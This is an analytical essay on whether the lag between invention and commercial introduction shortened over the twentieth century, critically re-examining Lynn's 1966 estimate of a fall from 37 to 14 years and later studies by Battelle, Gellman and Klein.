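# Did the lag from invention to commercial introduction shorten over the twentieth century?

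## The claim and the intervals it can refer to

An innovation lag is the number of years between an invention and its commercial introduction. Invention means the first working demonstration that a device, material or process is technically feasible, and commercial introduction means the first sale or commercial use. Lags vary widely. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, gave lags of one year for Freon refrigerants (1930 to 1931), 27 years for the zipper (1891 to 1918) and 79 years for the fluorescent lamp (1859 to 1938).

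Since the 1960s, many writers have held that these lags shrank over the twentieth century, from decades to a few years. In Frank Lynn's 1966 figures, for instance, the average falls from 37 years to 14. If lags did shrink, societies now get less warning of new inventions before they reach the market, which has long worried people. According to the National Academies' *The Sources and Rate of Technological Change in the U.S. Economy* (1987), much of the concern then about technology and jobs rested on a belief that technological change had sped up.

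The same belief now figures in arguments about artificial intelligence. Forecasters who expect advanced AI to arrive slowly cite the long lags of earlier technologies, and others answer that lags have become much shorter. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, expect gradual effects even if AI's capabilities keep advancing fast. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* takes the opposite view and describes AI as apparently the fastest-spreading technology ever. A 2026 essay, *ai is not normal technology*, rejects the comparison with the personal computer and instead compares AI to social media, search and the smartphone, which took off in years rather than decades. All three are mainly about how fast people adopt products already on sale, which is different from the innovation lag.

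Writers on lags often confuse four intervals: from a scientific discovery to an invention, from the invention to its commercial introduction, from the introduction to the entry of rival firms, and from the introduction to wide use. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks complains that people jump between different time scales and make outrageously wrong predictions as a result.

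### The transistor

A transistor is a small electronic amplifier in which a weak signal in one part controls a stronger current in another. Engineers used vacuum tubes for this before the transistor.

*The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson 1962) traces the science behind the transistor. By 1900 experimenters knew that certain materials, now called semiconductors, conducted electricity less well than metals. Unlike metals, these materials conducted better when warm, and they sometimes passed current more easily in one direction than in the other. Nobody could explain why. In 1931 the physicist A. H. Wilson published a quantum-mechanical model that contained most of what an explanation needed. Bell Telephone Laboratories had physicists working on semiconductors during the 1930s and started a dedicated project in 1946. Late in 1947 two members of the project, John Bardeen and Walter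 Brattain, had two contacts close together on a germanium crystal and saw that connecting a battery to one contact increased the current through the other. This was the first sign of a working transistor, and the experiment grew out of the failure of a quite different amplifier design.

The step from discovery to invention took 47 years if counted from the state of knowledge in 1900, sixteen from Wilson's paper, about ten from the start of Bell's research programme in the late 1930s, and no more than two from the post-war project. Each starting point is defensible. The sixteen years after Wilson's paper were partly due to researchers overlooking something his model already implied. Current in a semiconductor travels both as electrons and as "holes", which act like positive charges, and most researchers attended only to whichever kind was more numerous in a given crystal. The transistor depends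 on the scarcer kind as well. Nelson observed that anyone who took Wilson's model seriously should have known that both kinds were there, but the point was neglected until Bell's physicists had to confront it in the 1947 experiment.

The next interval is the innovation lag proper. The National Academies dated the end of the invention stage to 1947 and the innovation stage from 1947 to 1954, when Texas Instruments introduced a silicon transistor, which gives a lag of seven years. During that time, Bell showed a handbuilt "point contact" transistor in public in 1948 and a better design, the junction transistor, in 1951. Early transistors were likely to change their performance if someone slammed a door, Nelson wrote, and no one quite knew which uses would be profitable. Bell spent more on making the transistor reliable, finding circuits to suit it and learning to produce it cheaply than on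 the research that led to it.

But the seven-year figure is uncertain, because Bell's 1947 device and the 1954 product differed in material, design and maker, and any earlier sale of a germanium transistor would shorten the lag. Counting from the junction transistor of 1951 gives three years. Invention & Technology's *Sic Transit Transistor* dates the transistor's "introduction" to 1948. That was a public announcement, not a sale, but a compiler working through hundreds of histories could easily confuse the two and record a lag of one year.

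The vocabulary makes such mistakes more likely. Economists usually call the commercial introduction "the innovation", and they often credit the distinction between invention and innovation to Joseph Schumpeter. Science News' *What made the last century's great innovations possible?* quotes his 1911 definition of innovation as "the market introduction of a technical or organizational novelty". Godin (2013), in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, found the distinction in older writers too, including Jeremy Bentham. He also found that anthropologists, who had debated invention and diffusion since the nineteenth century, treated invention as innovation or as one kind of it. By 1968 the economist Edwin Mansfield was setting out a sequence of invention, innovation, imitation and diffusion, which became conventional. In ordinary speech, "innovation" still covers anything new,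 so a remark about the pace of innovation may refer to any of these stages or to none in particular.

The stages also overlap. Kline and Rosenberg argued in *An Overview of Innovation* that models of innovation as a smooth linear process badly misdescribe its causes. The transistor supports their argument, because physicists were still working out its basic theory after the invention, during the years that the National Academies assigned to innovation. The work is continuous, so any date that separates two stages is a convention. Such conventions can still be used to measure lags if the same ones apply to early and late cases.

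Another interval runs from a product's first sale to when other firms begin to enter the market. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, studied this interval for 46 products. It was probably short for the transistor. The economist Steven Klepper counted General Electric, RCA, Raytheon, Sylvania, Philco and Texas Instruments among the early leaders in semiconductors, so many firms were competing from near the start. The exact length depends on the date of the first sale, which is uncertain.

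Diffusion, the spread of a product among users after its commercial introduction, took far longer. When Nelson wrote, vacuum tubes still outsold transistors by roughly two to one in dollars. Tubes were cheaper for most jobs in which size and efficiency did not much matter, and they had improved since the transistor appeared, partly in response to it. The transistor had made its mark mostly in products that would have been uneconomical without it, especially very compact computers. A quarter of a century later, the National Academies described its diffusion as still going on. By then the technology itself had changed, with the typical line connecting components narrowing from 30 micrometres in 1960 to about one micrometre in the mid-1980s. Diffusion has no natural end, so a researcher has to pick a threshold, such as the year in which the new product outsells the old one, and the length of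 the interval depends on that choice.

### Why a trend in one interval need not hold in another

Each interval depends on different factors. The step from discovery to invention depends on what scientists know and what they happen to notice. Bringing an invention to market, as the National Academies noted, costs far more and is therefore more sensitive to the investment climate and to firms' expectations of future markets. Development accounted for more than 65 per cent of privately financed research and development spending in the United States in typical years between 1960 and 1985. Diffusion depends on cost and on rules specific to each market, such as the regulation of medicines or air travel. A change that shortens one interval, such as a larger supply of capital for new firms, may leave the others unchanged.

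Another reason is that the commercial introduction ends one interval and begins the next two, so moving its date shortens the interval on one side and lengthens those on the other by the same number of years. Fifteen years passed between the transistor's invention in 1947 and Nelson's paper in 1962. Dating the introduction to 1954 gives a lag of seven years and eight years of diffusion, while dating it to 1948 gives one and fourteen. If firms came to sell new products earlier and in a cruder state than they once did, innovation lags would fall and diffusion would appear to slow down, but buyers might be able to get a dependable product no sooner than before.

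Agarwal and Gort found that the competitor-entry interval fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the century to 3.4 years for products of 1967 to 1986. At the end of that period, the National Academies concluded that rates of invention, innovation and diffusion in the United States had not risen over the previous two decades, though technology seemed to be passing between countries faster than before. Both findings can be true, because competitors can enter a market sooner without inventions reaching it any sooner. The National Academies' evidence is also indirect. Part of it is that growth in the number of patents slowed from 3.7 per cent a year in the late 1960s to about zero in the 1970s. Patent counts measure how much people invent, and a country could produce fewer inventions each year while bringing each one to market more quickly.

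### Means and medians

Even once the interval is chosen, an average lag can mislead because the distribution of lags is skewed. No lag can be shorter than zero, but a few last half a century or more.

Enos encountered this when he asked whether lags follow any pattern. He reasoned that an innovation consists of many steps, such as raising capital, building a plant and finding customers. If each step takes a random amount of time, independent of the others, the totals should follow the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. He collected lags for 35 products and processes, from the steam engine to Terylene. Their mean was 13.6 years and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 16.3. Enos called that an unlikely pair of figures for a normal distribution. A normal distribution with those figures would give about one product in five a negative lag.

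The median lag is only 8 years, and 27 of the 35 products had lags below the mean of 13.6. Three products, the fluorescent lamp (79 years), the gyro-compass (56) and the mechanical cotton picker (53), account for nearly two-fifths of all the years in the table. Without them, the mean drops to 9.0 but the median only to 7.5. A mean can therefore fall steeply between two periods just because the earlier one includes a couple of very slow products. The median is less affected by such cases, but it will miss a real change confined to the slowest products.

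### What to ask of a claimed trend

Anyone who meets a figure for shrinking lags should put these questions to it:

- Which interval does it measure?
- Which events supplied the start and end dates?
- How did the cases come into the sample?
- Which lags had not yet ended when the author drew the sample?
- By which date did the author sort the cases into periods?

Enos chose products whose dates were easy to find, and he warned that pooling different industries and eras might bias the result. Mechanical innovations seemed to have the shortest lags in his table and electronic ones the longest, so a change in the mix of industries could move the average even if the lag within each industry stayed the same. Kline and Rosenberg pointed out that the overwhelming majority of inventions recorded at the US Patent Office never reached the market, which means they have no innovation lag to measure.

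Inventions that have not yet reached the market are harder to notice. A product invented in 1940 could enter a table published in 1962 only if its lag was 22 years or less, whereas one invented in 1860 could have had a lag of a century. Such a table will therefore tend to show shorter lags for recent inventions, even if lags did not shorten.

This is one reason why the sorting date matters so much. A cohort is a group of innovations sorted together by the date of one event, usually invention or introduction. Enos drew no trend from his table, but his dates allow one. Leaving out the five eighteenth-century spinning machines and steam engines, and dividing the other thirty products at 1920, gives these lags in years:

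| Sorted by | Before 1920 | 1920 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Date of invention | mean 23.5, median 11.5 (14 products) | mean 7.3, median 6 (16 products) |
| Date of introduction | mean 17.0, median 8 (9 products) | mean 13.9, median 8 (21 products) |

Both rows cover the same products with the same lags. When the products are sorted by invention date, the mean lag falls by more than two-thirds and the median by nearly half. When they are sorted by introduction date, the mean falls by less than a fifth and the median does not change. Much of the difference comes from the fluorescent lamp and the cotton picker, which count as early inventions but late introductions. Thirty products chosen for convenience cannot establish how lags changed over a century, but they show that the same lags can appear to fall sharply or hardly at all, depending on which date is used to sort them.

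## Reading the 1966 estimate that lags had fallen from 37 years to 14

The figures of 37 and 14 years come from a study of 20 innovations that Frank Lynn prepared for a US government commission, the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. They appeared in a short table in the commission's main report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966).

Congress created the Commission in August 1964, after a decade of persistent unemployment. Many people blamed machines, and some feared that automation would eventually leave only a few jobs. The fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the trade union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson of the computer maker IBM. Their first task was to assess the effects and pace of technological change, looking ten years ahead. Lags mattered for that forecast because if discoveries normally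 take many years to reach the market, most of the inventions that will displace workers in the next decade already exist, and a government can look for them and prepare.

The Commission asked outside experts for studies on most of its major points. Lynn's study, which examined how quickly modern industry develops new technology and how quickly that technology spreads, appeared in the second volume of appendices, *Employment impact of technology change* (National Commission, 1966). The members thought such studies valuable but said they did not endorse the findings of any of them. They still relied on Lynn's numbers when they wrote that the lag between discovery and commercial application had shortened.

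### The two stages

Lynn divided the road from discovery to market into two stages. The incubation period starts with the basic discovery and the proof that the idea is technically feasible. It ends when someone recognises the commercial potential and commits money to developing it. The commercial development period runs from that commitment, which must serve a reasonably well-defined commercial goal, to the introduction of a product or process. The Commission printed these averages, in years:

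| Period | Incubation | Commercial development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–44 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–64 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The total fell by 23 years, 21 from shorter incubation and two from shorter commercial development. Development took a year longer between the wars than before 1920, so the Commission's statement that every step had accelerated is true only when comparing the first row with the last.

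The contrast is milder in percentage terms, with incubation falling by 70 per cent and development by 29 per cent. Shorter development also accounted for three of the ten years saved between the interwar and post-war rows. But a drop of two or three years between averages of a few cases each is hard to tell from chance. On Lynn's figures, firms started development much sooner but then took nearly as long as before to turn a prototype into a product, which the totals alone don't show.

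Bloomquist (1976), in *A Survey of Satellite Power Stations*, went back to the 20 cases to judge how long it might take to develop a solar power plant in orbit. On this account, little or nothing concrete happens during incubation, the years before development starts. Engineers know the device can work, but several elements are missing, and nobody can see a commercial use until somebody supplies them.

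### How much twenty cases can bear

The Commission described Lynn's cases as a limited sample of major innovations from the previous 60 to 70 years and did not say how Lynn had chosen them. Commercial development of all 20 began between 1885 and 1950. If Lynn sorted them by that date, the row for 1945 to 1964 covers only innovations whose commercial development began between 1945 and 1950.

Twenty innovations over three periods average fewer than seven per period. PRC (1976), the contractor Bloomquist worked for, gave averages for all the cases together of 19 years for incubation and 7 for commercial development, or 26 in total. A split of seven, seven and six cases would reproduce those averages, but so would other splits. If seven innovations have a mean incubation of 30 years and one of them took 70, the other six average only about 23. PRC also noted that the cases varied widely, particularly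 in incubation. Nearly all of the decline is in incubation, the stage where an average over a few cases is least reliable.

Bloomquist's survey includes chronologies of individual innovations, with Lynn's stages as headings. Several of them stop in 1965, just before the Commission reported, and they almost certainly come from Lynn's study. Four of the chronologies give these intervals:

| Innovation | Incubation begins | Commercial development begins | Years of incubation | Lynn's mean for that period |
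|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1903 | 1909 | 6 | 30 |
| Television | 1907 | 1929 | 22 | 16 |
| Electronic computer | 1929 | 1946 | 17 | 9 |
| Numerically controlled machine tools | 1930 | 1948 | 18 | 9 |

The airplane, the earliest of the four, had by far the shortest incubation. PRC dated its feasibility to the Wright brothers' twelve-second flight of 1903 and the start of its commercial development to 1909, when the US Army placed its first order with them. The two post-war cases, the computer and the machine tools, took about twice as long as the post-war average. If the post-war group had six members, these two would account for 35 of its 54 years, leaving an average of about five years for the other four. A later writer picked out the four examples, so they may not be typical of the 20. Still, they suggest that incubation times varied widely around the averages, and that some very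 slow early innovations must have raised the average in the first row to 30 years.

The chronologies also use the starting point loosely. Lynn's definition names two events, a basic discovery and a proof of feasibility, which can be decades apart. Incubation for the airplane starts with a machine that flew, but PRC started the computer's incubation in 1929 with a series of special-purpose calculating machines. ENIAC, the first vacuum tube electronic computer on the list, went into operation in 1946, the year incubation ends. The UNIVAC I, the first electronic computer introduced for commercial applications, followed in 1951. Lynn's two stages therefore total 22 years, although the UNIVAC I came only five years after ENIAC.

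Numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions, are an even clearer example. PRC dated the start of their incubation to a 1930 patent for controlling tools by punched cards. Commercial development began in 1948 with an Air Force contract to investigate whether numerical control was feasible. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a prototype in 1952, and manufacturers exhibited commercial tools in 1955. The lag was 25 years by Lynn's stages, but three years counted from the prototype, the first working model.

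Lynn's total can be longer than the innovation lag because it can include years before anyone had made the invention. In these examples, including those years hides a decline rather than creating one. Counted from the first working model, the innovation lag falls modestly, from six years for the airplane (if the Army's order counts as the first sale) to five for the computer and three for the machine tools, while the incubation periods of the same innovations rise.

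Television's innovation lag is harder to determine because either of two devices could count as the invention. PRC's chronology starts incubation in 1907, with a patented device that received pictures from a nearby mechanical transmitter. Vladimir Zworykin did not have a practical electronic scanning tube until 1928. The Dumont company made the first commercial set in 1939, 32 years after the 1907 device and 11 years after Zworykin's tube.

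### Mansfield's figures and the Commission's verdict

Edwin Mansfield also prepared a study for the Commission, based on 12 innovations in four industries. Most were equipment that one business sells to another, such as diesel locomotives, continuous mining machines, wide-strip steel mills and high-speed bottle fillers. Mansfield put the average lag from invention to commercial introduction at about 14 years. It took another 1 to 15 years for half the firms in the industry to adopt the innovation. Mansfield found only a slight and unclear tendency for innovations to spread faster than in the past.

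The Commission thought Mansfield's times were not very different from Lynn's. They do match Lynn's post-war total, which is also 14 years. But Mansfield's innovations entered use over several decades, beginning in the 1890s, so it is fairer to compare them with Lynn's average for all periods, which is 26 years, or 12 years longer. The gap is wider still for Lynn's industrial innovations alone, which averaged 34 years. Some of the gap may arise because Mansfield counted from the invention, while Lynn sometimes counted from long before it. Twelve years is about half of the whole decline that Lynn reported, so the averages could have changed considerably if the chronologies reached further back in some periods than in others.

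Mansfield's doubts about the trend concerned diffusion, so they don't affect Lynn's figures for the lag. They do count against Lynn's finding that diffusion had sped up considerably between the early part of the century and the interwar years, and slightly more after 1945. The Commission cited no measured decline in the lag other than Lynn's.

The Commission wrote that a small number of case studies could not be conclusive, although it saw evidence of faster development. It concluded more broadly that the pace of technological change had increased in recent decades, but that there had been no sharp break and none was likely in the next ten years. It said it did not know whether the computer, nuclear power and molecular biology were more revolutionary than the telephone, electric power and bacteriology had been. Seven members added comments to the chapter. Five wanted a more urgent tone and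 two wanted more credit for the benefits of technology, but none disputed Lynn's figures.

For the economy as a whole, the Commission preferred to look at productivity. Output per hour of work in the private economy grew by 2 per cent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by 3.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1965. Without agriculture, the increase was smaller, from 2 per cent to 2.5. The members judged Lynn's estimate of shortening lags "quite consistent" with these numbers.

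The figures on output per hour lend little support to the claim that lags shortened. Output per hour depends on education, health and equipment as well as on new technology, as the Commission itself pointed out, and the earlier period includes the Depression. A shorter lag can also raise the rate of new introductions only for a time, so a lasting rise in productivity growth needs some other cause. If inventors produce one important invention a year and the lag falls by 23 years, the market receives 23 more inventions during the fall than it would have with a constant lag. Once the lag settles, the market is back to one invention a year.

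The Commission wrote that major discoveries might wait as long as 14 years for even small-scale commercial use, and perhaps another five before they had a large effect on the economy. It concluded that the government would have warning of most discoveries that would matter economically within ten years, because they were already in a recognisable stage of commercial development. This holds if every innovation takes the average time. An innovation with a large effect by 1976 would have to reach the market by about 1971, and with five years of commercial development before that, it would have entered that stage by 1966. But 14 years was an average, and an innovation that moved faster could still have surprised the government. Any further shortening of the lag would have made such surprises more common.

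### Reasons to expect a real shortening

The sample is weak, but a decline concentrated in incubation is what one would expect if companies had become quicker to notice and adopt discoveries. The Commission attributed recent progress in science and engineering to more spending on research and development, longer and deeper education, the growth of cities and better communications. Historians have since gathered much better evidence on changes in how invention was organised.

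Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2024), in *Inventing Modern Invention*, combined records of about 1.6 million US patents with the census and surveys of industrial laboratories. In the nineteenth century, craftsmen and mechanics dominated American invention, and those who worked in teams often worked with relatives. Many inventors never meant to sell a product themselves and instead sold their patents, often through lawyers and other intermediaries. Firms spent a good deal of money finding out which patents were for sale, but few saw any point in hiring people to invent. In 1885 the head of the patent department at American Bell, the telephone company, told management that it would never pay to keep "an establishment of professional inventors". A workable invention could therefore easily go undeveloped for years until it found an owner with the necessary capital and customers.

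The share of patents that came from teams had been slowly declining, but in the 1920s it abruptly began to climb. Almost all of the increase up to 1945 came from firms and their laboratories. Hartog and colleagues found that by the 1940s engineers made up a quarter of all inventors, though only 0.7 per cent of the labour force. Between 1940 and 1945 almost 15,000 firms took out patents, and the 1,172 with research laboratories accounted for a quarter of all US patents.

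A laboratory might shorten incubation by bringing people who follow the science into the same organisation as people who know what the firm can make and sell, so that nobody has to find a buyer for a discovery on the open market. A team with several specialities can supply some of the missing elements that hold an invention back. In the data of Hartog and colleagues, teams in firms and laboratories were more likely than independent teams to combine kinds of technology that nobody had combined before. They also worked together more often and over longer distances. A large firm has a strong motive to look for improvements, because it can apply each one to its whole output. American Bell's successor, AT&T, eventually ran the laboratory that invented the transistor.

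The supply of trained people grew at the same time. Hartog and colleagues cite estimates that, from 1900, the share of young Americans finishing secondary school rose from 6 per cent to 30 per cent by 1930, and enrolment in higher education rose from 4 per cent of 18-year-olds to 16 per cent by 1940. Inventors also came to rely more on academic literature, which suggests that news of discoveries was reaching people who could use it. The First World War probably helped too. When the British blockade cut off German goods, American companies saw how much they depended on German laboratories for dyes and chemicals, and after the war the US government helped them to compete.

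Federal money can also shorten the lag, because a government may pay for development before any firm can see a profit in it. The machine tools are an example. According to the PRC chronology, the Air Force paid for the feasibility study and for MIT's later work, MIT gave its results to all interested companies at no cost in 1953, and the Air Force placed its first orders in 1955. Lynn's federally funded innovations had shorter lags on average than the privately funded ones.

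The dates fit reasonably well, since Lynn's incubation period falls from 30 years to 16 between the early and interwar rows, just when laboratories spread. Patents do not record the first working model or the first sale, so Hartog and colleagues show that a plausible cause was present but do not measure its effect on lags. They also found that inventors' learning curves lengthened in the same decade, which would tend to slow invention. Laboratories were not indispensable either. The Wright brothers, a family team of the old kind, had an Army order within six years of their first flight.

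The advantage of organised research may not have lasted, either. Hartog and colleagues report that the link between company teams and radically new combinations weakened after 1950, and that by the last quarter of the century independent teams were producing such combinations more often. If laboratories had shortened incubation mainly by bringing different technologies together, that effect could have faded soon after Lynn's last cases began development.

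The commercial development period is a further difficulty for this explanation. Industrial laboratories spend most of their money on development, so their growth should have shortened that stage at least as much as incubation. In Lynn's table, however, development took an average of eight years between the wars, when laboratories were multiplying, and seven before. Perhaps products became more complicated as fast as laboratories became better at developing them. Laboratories may also have begun to fund ideas earlier, when the ideas still needed a good deal of work. Some of the time that Lynn counted as incubation in early cases would then have been counted as development in later ones, and the table would understate the improvement in development.

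## Comparing it with the government-commissioned studies that followed

Between 1968 and 1987, several more studies dated inventions and their arrival on the market. The US government paid for most of them, for different purposes. The National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds basic research, wanted to know what such research contributed to new products, while its governing board wanted to see how American industry compared with its rivals. None of these studies shows anything like Lynn's fall from 37 years to 14. But most of the innovations in them reached the market after 1945, so the studies provide little evidence about the first half of the century.

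### Case histories for the National Science Foundation

The Foundation's first study, TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science), was published in 1968. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology traced five innovations, including magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memories), the video tape recorder and the oral contraceptive, back through the discoveries behind them. They wanted to see how much had come from research done with no product in view. This method covers the path from science to invention, which can begin decades before anyone thinks of the product. Five cases are also too few to show whether lags changed.

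Battelle Columbus Laboratories, a contract research organisation, produced the successor study in 1973. It measured each innovation from "first conception" to "first realization". These are nine of its cases in order of realisation, with the dates that L. Edward Klein gave in *From Invention to Commercialization* (1977):

| Innovation | Conception | Realisation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | 1908 | 1933 | 25 |
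| Organophosphorus insecticides | 1934 | 1947 | 13 |
| Magnetic ferrites | 1933 | 1955 | 22 |
| Hybrid small grains | 1937 | 1956 | 19 |
| Video tape recorder | 1950 | 1956 | 6 |
| Electrophotography | 1937 | 1959 | 22 |
| Heart pacemaker | 1928 | 1960 | 32 |
| Oral contraceptive | 1951 | 1960 | 9 |
| Green Revolution wheat | 1950 | 1966 | 16 |

The mean period was 18.2 years. The three innovations completed since 1960 averaged 19 years, and Battelle saw no evidence that the period was getting shorter.

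Three cases are weak evidence that lags had stopped shrinking. The pacemaker took 32 years, and without it the other two average 12.5 years, well below the 17.8 of the six earlier innovations. The result also changes if the nine cases are grouped by date of conception instead of date of realisation. Only hybrid corn was complete before 1945, so even if Battelle was right that lags had stopped shrinking by the 1960s, they could still have shrunk a great deal between 1900 and 1945, as they do in Lynn's table.

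Battelle's explanation of why the lags varied is more useful than its average. The pacemaker met social taboos and opposition from doctors, and the Second World War drew medical resources away from it, but the lack of the necessary electronics and materials was probably the more serious obstacle. The video tape recorder needed only existing technology, and it took six years. On this account, the lag depends largely on how far an idea is ahead of the technology it needs. This fits Bloomquist's view, drawn from Lynn's cases, that missing elements delay inventions.

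A conception also comes earlier than a working model, so Battelle's intervals are longer than innovation lags in the strict sense. Dating inventions from their conception was common at the time. In *The conditions for success in technological innovation*, a report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, Pavitt and Wald (1971) defined invention as the idea of how science and technology could be applied in a new way.

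### Gellman's larger sample

Gellman Research Associates produced a much larger body of data two years after Battelle's. The National Science Board, which oversees the Foundation, had commissioned the study for *Science Indicators 1974*, a statistical report to the President and Congress. An international panel of experts rated 1,300 major innovations from six countries for their technological, economic and social importance. Gellman studied the 500 with the highest ratings, all of which had entered the market between 1953 and 1973. They included nuclear reactors, integrated circuits and double-knit synthetics.

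The intervals ranged from less than a year to 82 years. For the 277 innovations from American manufacturing, the mean was 7.8 years for those introduced in 1953–59, 6.9 for 1960–66 and 7.2 for 1967–73. The Board concluded that the interval in the latest period was shorter than in the 1950s but somewhat longer than in the early 1960s, and mentioned a suggestion that federal regulation had lengthened it again.

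These changes are small for a sample with such a long tail. Adding a single 82-year lag to a group of about 93 innovations raises the mean by roughly 0.8 years, nearly as much as the difference between the highest and lowest of the three figures.

The mix of industries explains most of what is left. The Board sorted manufacturing into three groups by research intensity, meaning how much of their money and staff the industries devoted to research and development. Chemicals, machinery, electrical equipment, aircraft and instruments were in the top group. Food, textiles, lumber, paper and primary metals were in the bottom one. The mean intervals, in years, were:

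| Introduced | All manufacturing | High intensity | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–59 | 7.8 | 6.1 | 8.5 | 12.1 |
| 1967–73 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 12.0 |
| Whole period | 7.3 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 11.1 |

The overall mean fell by 0.6 years from the first row to the second, yet no group's mean fell by more than 0.2, and the middle group's rose by 0.8. The overall mean fell because the mix of industries changed, which is known as a composition effect. High-intensity industries produced 52 per cent of the innovations in 1953–56, 78 per cent in 1965–68 and 66 per cent in 1969–73. If each group's mean had stayed at its whole-period value, the changing shares alone would have taken the overall mean from 7.7 years in 1953–56 to 6.9 in 1965–68 and back up to 7.2 in 1969–73, almost exactly matching the means the Board reported.

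The Board also gave means by country, this time for all industries and with the period cut in two:

| Country | 1953–62 | 1963–73 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| United Kingdom | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| France | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| West Germany | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Japan | too few cases | 3.6 |

Here the American mean fell by two years, the study's best evidence of shortening. But manufacturing supplied 277 of the 319 American innovations, and its mean fell by only 0.6 years between the first period and the last. Much of the two-year drop must therefore come from the other 42 innovations or from the choice of 1963 as the dividing year. Britain's mean rose by more than the American mean fell. The samples from outside the United States were small, and the Board called the national trends "somewhat tenuous".

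The mix of innovations also changed in how new the technology was. Gellman asked the innovating companies to rate their own products on a scale from imitation to "radical breakthrough". Among the American innovations rated in the top three categories, the share of breakthroughs fell from 35 per cent in 1953–59 to 18 per cent in 1967–73, while the share of "major technological advance" rose from 19 to 41 per cent. The Board published these shares without the intervals for each category. If breakthroughs take longer than lesser advances, their falling share would have lowered the average interval even if no company worked faster.

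The country figures are only weak evidence that breakthroughs took longer to reach the market. Companies rated 8 per cent of Japan's innovations as breakthroughs and 56 per cent of Britain's, and in 1963–73 Japan had the shortest mean interval and Britain the longest. In 1953–62, however, Britain's was the shortest of the four the Board could calculate.

The dates are imprecise. The Board treated invention in one passage as the first conception of an innovation and in another as the point at which someone determines that the idea is technically feasible, which can be years later. It acknowledged that invention is hard to date and that intervals from different studies are usually not strictly comparable.

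Even so, just before Gellman's figures it printed Lynn's totals of 37, 24 and 14 years under the heading "Average time between invention and innovation", although Lynn had counted from the basic discovery, which often came long before the invention. Lynn's last period runs from 1945 to 1964 and Gellman's first two from 1953 to 1966, so these figures describe largely the same years. The difference between Lynn's 14 years and Gellman's 7 comes mainly from what each study counted and which innovations it included, but anyone reading from one to the other will think that the lag had halved again.

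The National Science Board's *Science Indicators 1976* (1977) reused Gellman's innovations in tables on company size, radicalness and sources of technology, but its index lists no table of the intervals. The Board said it had dropped a few indicators after evaluating their usefulness, statistical significance and reliability, and the intervals were probably among them.

### Long lags as an argument for patents

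Klein's 1977 review, the source of Battelle's dates above, was not a government study. Klein was director of licensing at the chemical company Monsanto and wanted to supply facts for the debate on how long patents should last. Long lags strengthen the case for long patents, because a patent that expires soon after a product becomes profitable is worth little to the company that developed it. Klein warned that a shorter term would destroy an important incentive. Klein therefore had a reason to look for slow cases, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

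The review starts from a proposition by James Bright, a writer on technology management, that the full process of innovation usually takes upwards of ten years and quite often 25. Klein concluded that this span had not changed much and seemed unlikely to. The claim covers only "radical" innovations, those that lead to important patents.

Klein's interval is also longer than the innovation lag. It runs from the initial idea to the first year in which a product's gross profits cover that year's expenses. In Bright's eight stages of innovation, commercial introduction is the sixth and this break-even point is part of the seventh, so Klein's interval includes some years in which the product was already on sale.

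The measured lag for the Xerox copier depends heavily on the endpoint chosen. By Bright's account, Chester Carlson began work in 1934, and the invention broke even some 20 years later, around 1955 to 1957, on machines for making printing plates. The office copier Carlson had wanted took about five more years. Battelle used different start and end dates and got 22 years.

For evidence from inside a company, Klein used seven Monsanto projects, timed from first conception to commercial success:

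| Project | Conception | Success | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrilan acrylic fibre | 1943 | 1962 | 19 |
| Polyelectrolytes | 1943 | 1965 | 22 |
| Skydrol hydraulic fluid | 1948 | 1955 | 7 |
| Early grass-specific herbicides | 1950 | 1960 | 10 |
| AstroTurf stadium surfaces | 1963 | 1973 | 10 |
| Cerex non-woven fabric | 1963 | 1973 | 10 |
| AstroTurf door mats | 1965 | 1971 | 6 |

The seven projects took from 6 to 22 years, with a mean of 12. Klein did not compare early projects with late ones, but the four conceived by 1950 averaged 14.5 years and the three from the 1960s averaged 8.7. Seven projects are too few to show that the lag fell, particularly since slower projects from the 1960s would still have been unfinished in 1977. But these seven are poor support for the claim that nothing had changed.

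Klein's list of 20 major chemical innovations is better because it goes back much further. The products run from hardened fats, a commercial success by 1909, to polyester fibre in 1953. Klein wrote that fewer than half took less than ten years, but in the table 11 of the 20 did, including DDT at three years, insulin at five and Teflon at six. The mean is about 10 years and the median 8, so a typical case falls below Klein's range of 10 to 25.

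Almost all of the apparent change in these intervals over time comes from silicones, which took 39 years, from 1904 to 1943. The mean interval falls from 13.1 years for products invented before 1925 to 8.1 for those invented later. When the products are grouped by date of success instead, it rises from 8.5 years for those that succeeded before 1940 to 12.1 for the rest. Without silicones, both trends nearly vanish, with means of 9.4 and 8.1 years by date of invention and 8.5 and 8.8 by date of success. The chemicals therefore support Klein's view that little had changed, though their intervals were shorter than Klein argued.

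Klein also had some evidence that regulation caused a delay earlier innovators had not faced. Pesticides that the Environmental Protection Agency registered in 1974–75 had been discovered an average of 97 months (about eight years) earlier. Of that time, 42 months passed between a company's first petition for experimental registration and full approval. Companies also had to run feeding studies on animals, which took two and a half to three years. Such rules could lengthen the lag in one industry while laboratories shortened it in others, and an average across industries would not show either change.

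### Which figures bear on Lynn's

The 1987 National Academies panel found "no across-the-board increase" in the rates at which Americans introduced and adopted new technologies. This finding is about rates, not lags, so it neither supports nor contradicts Lynn's figures.

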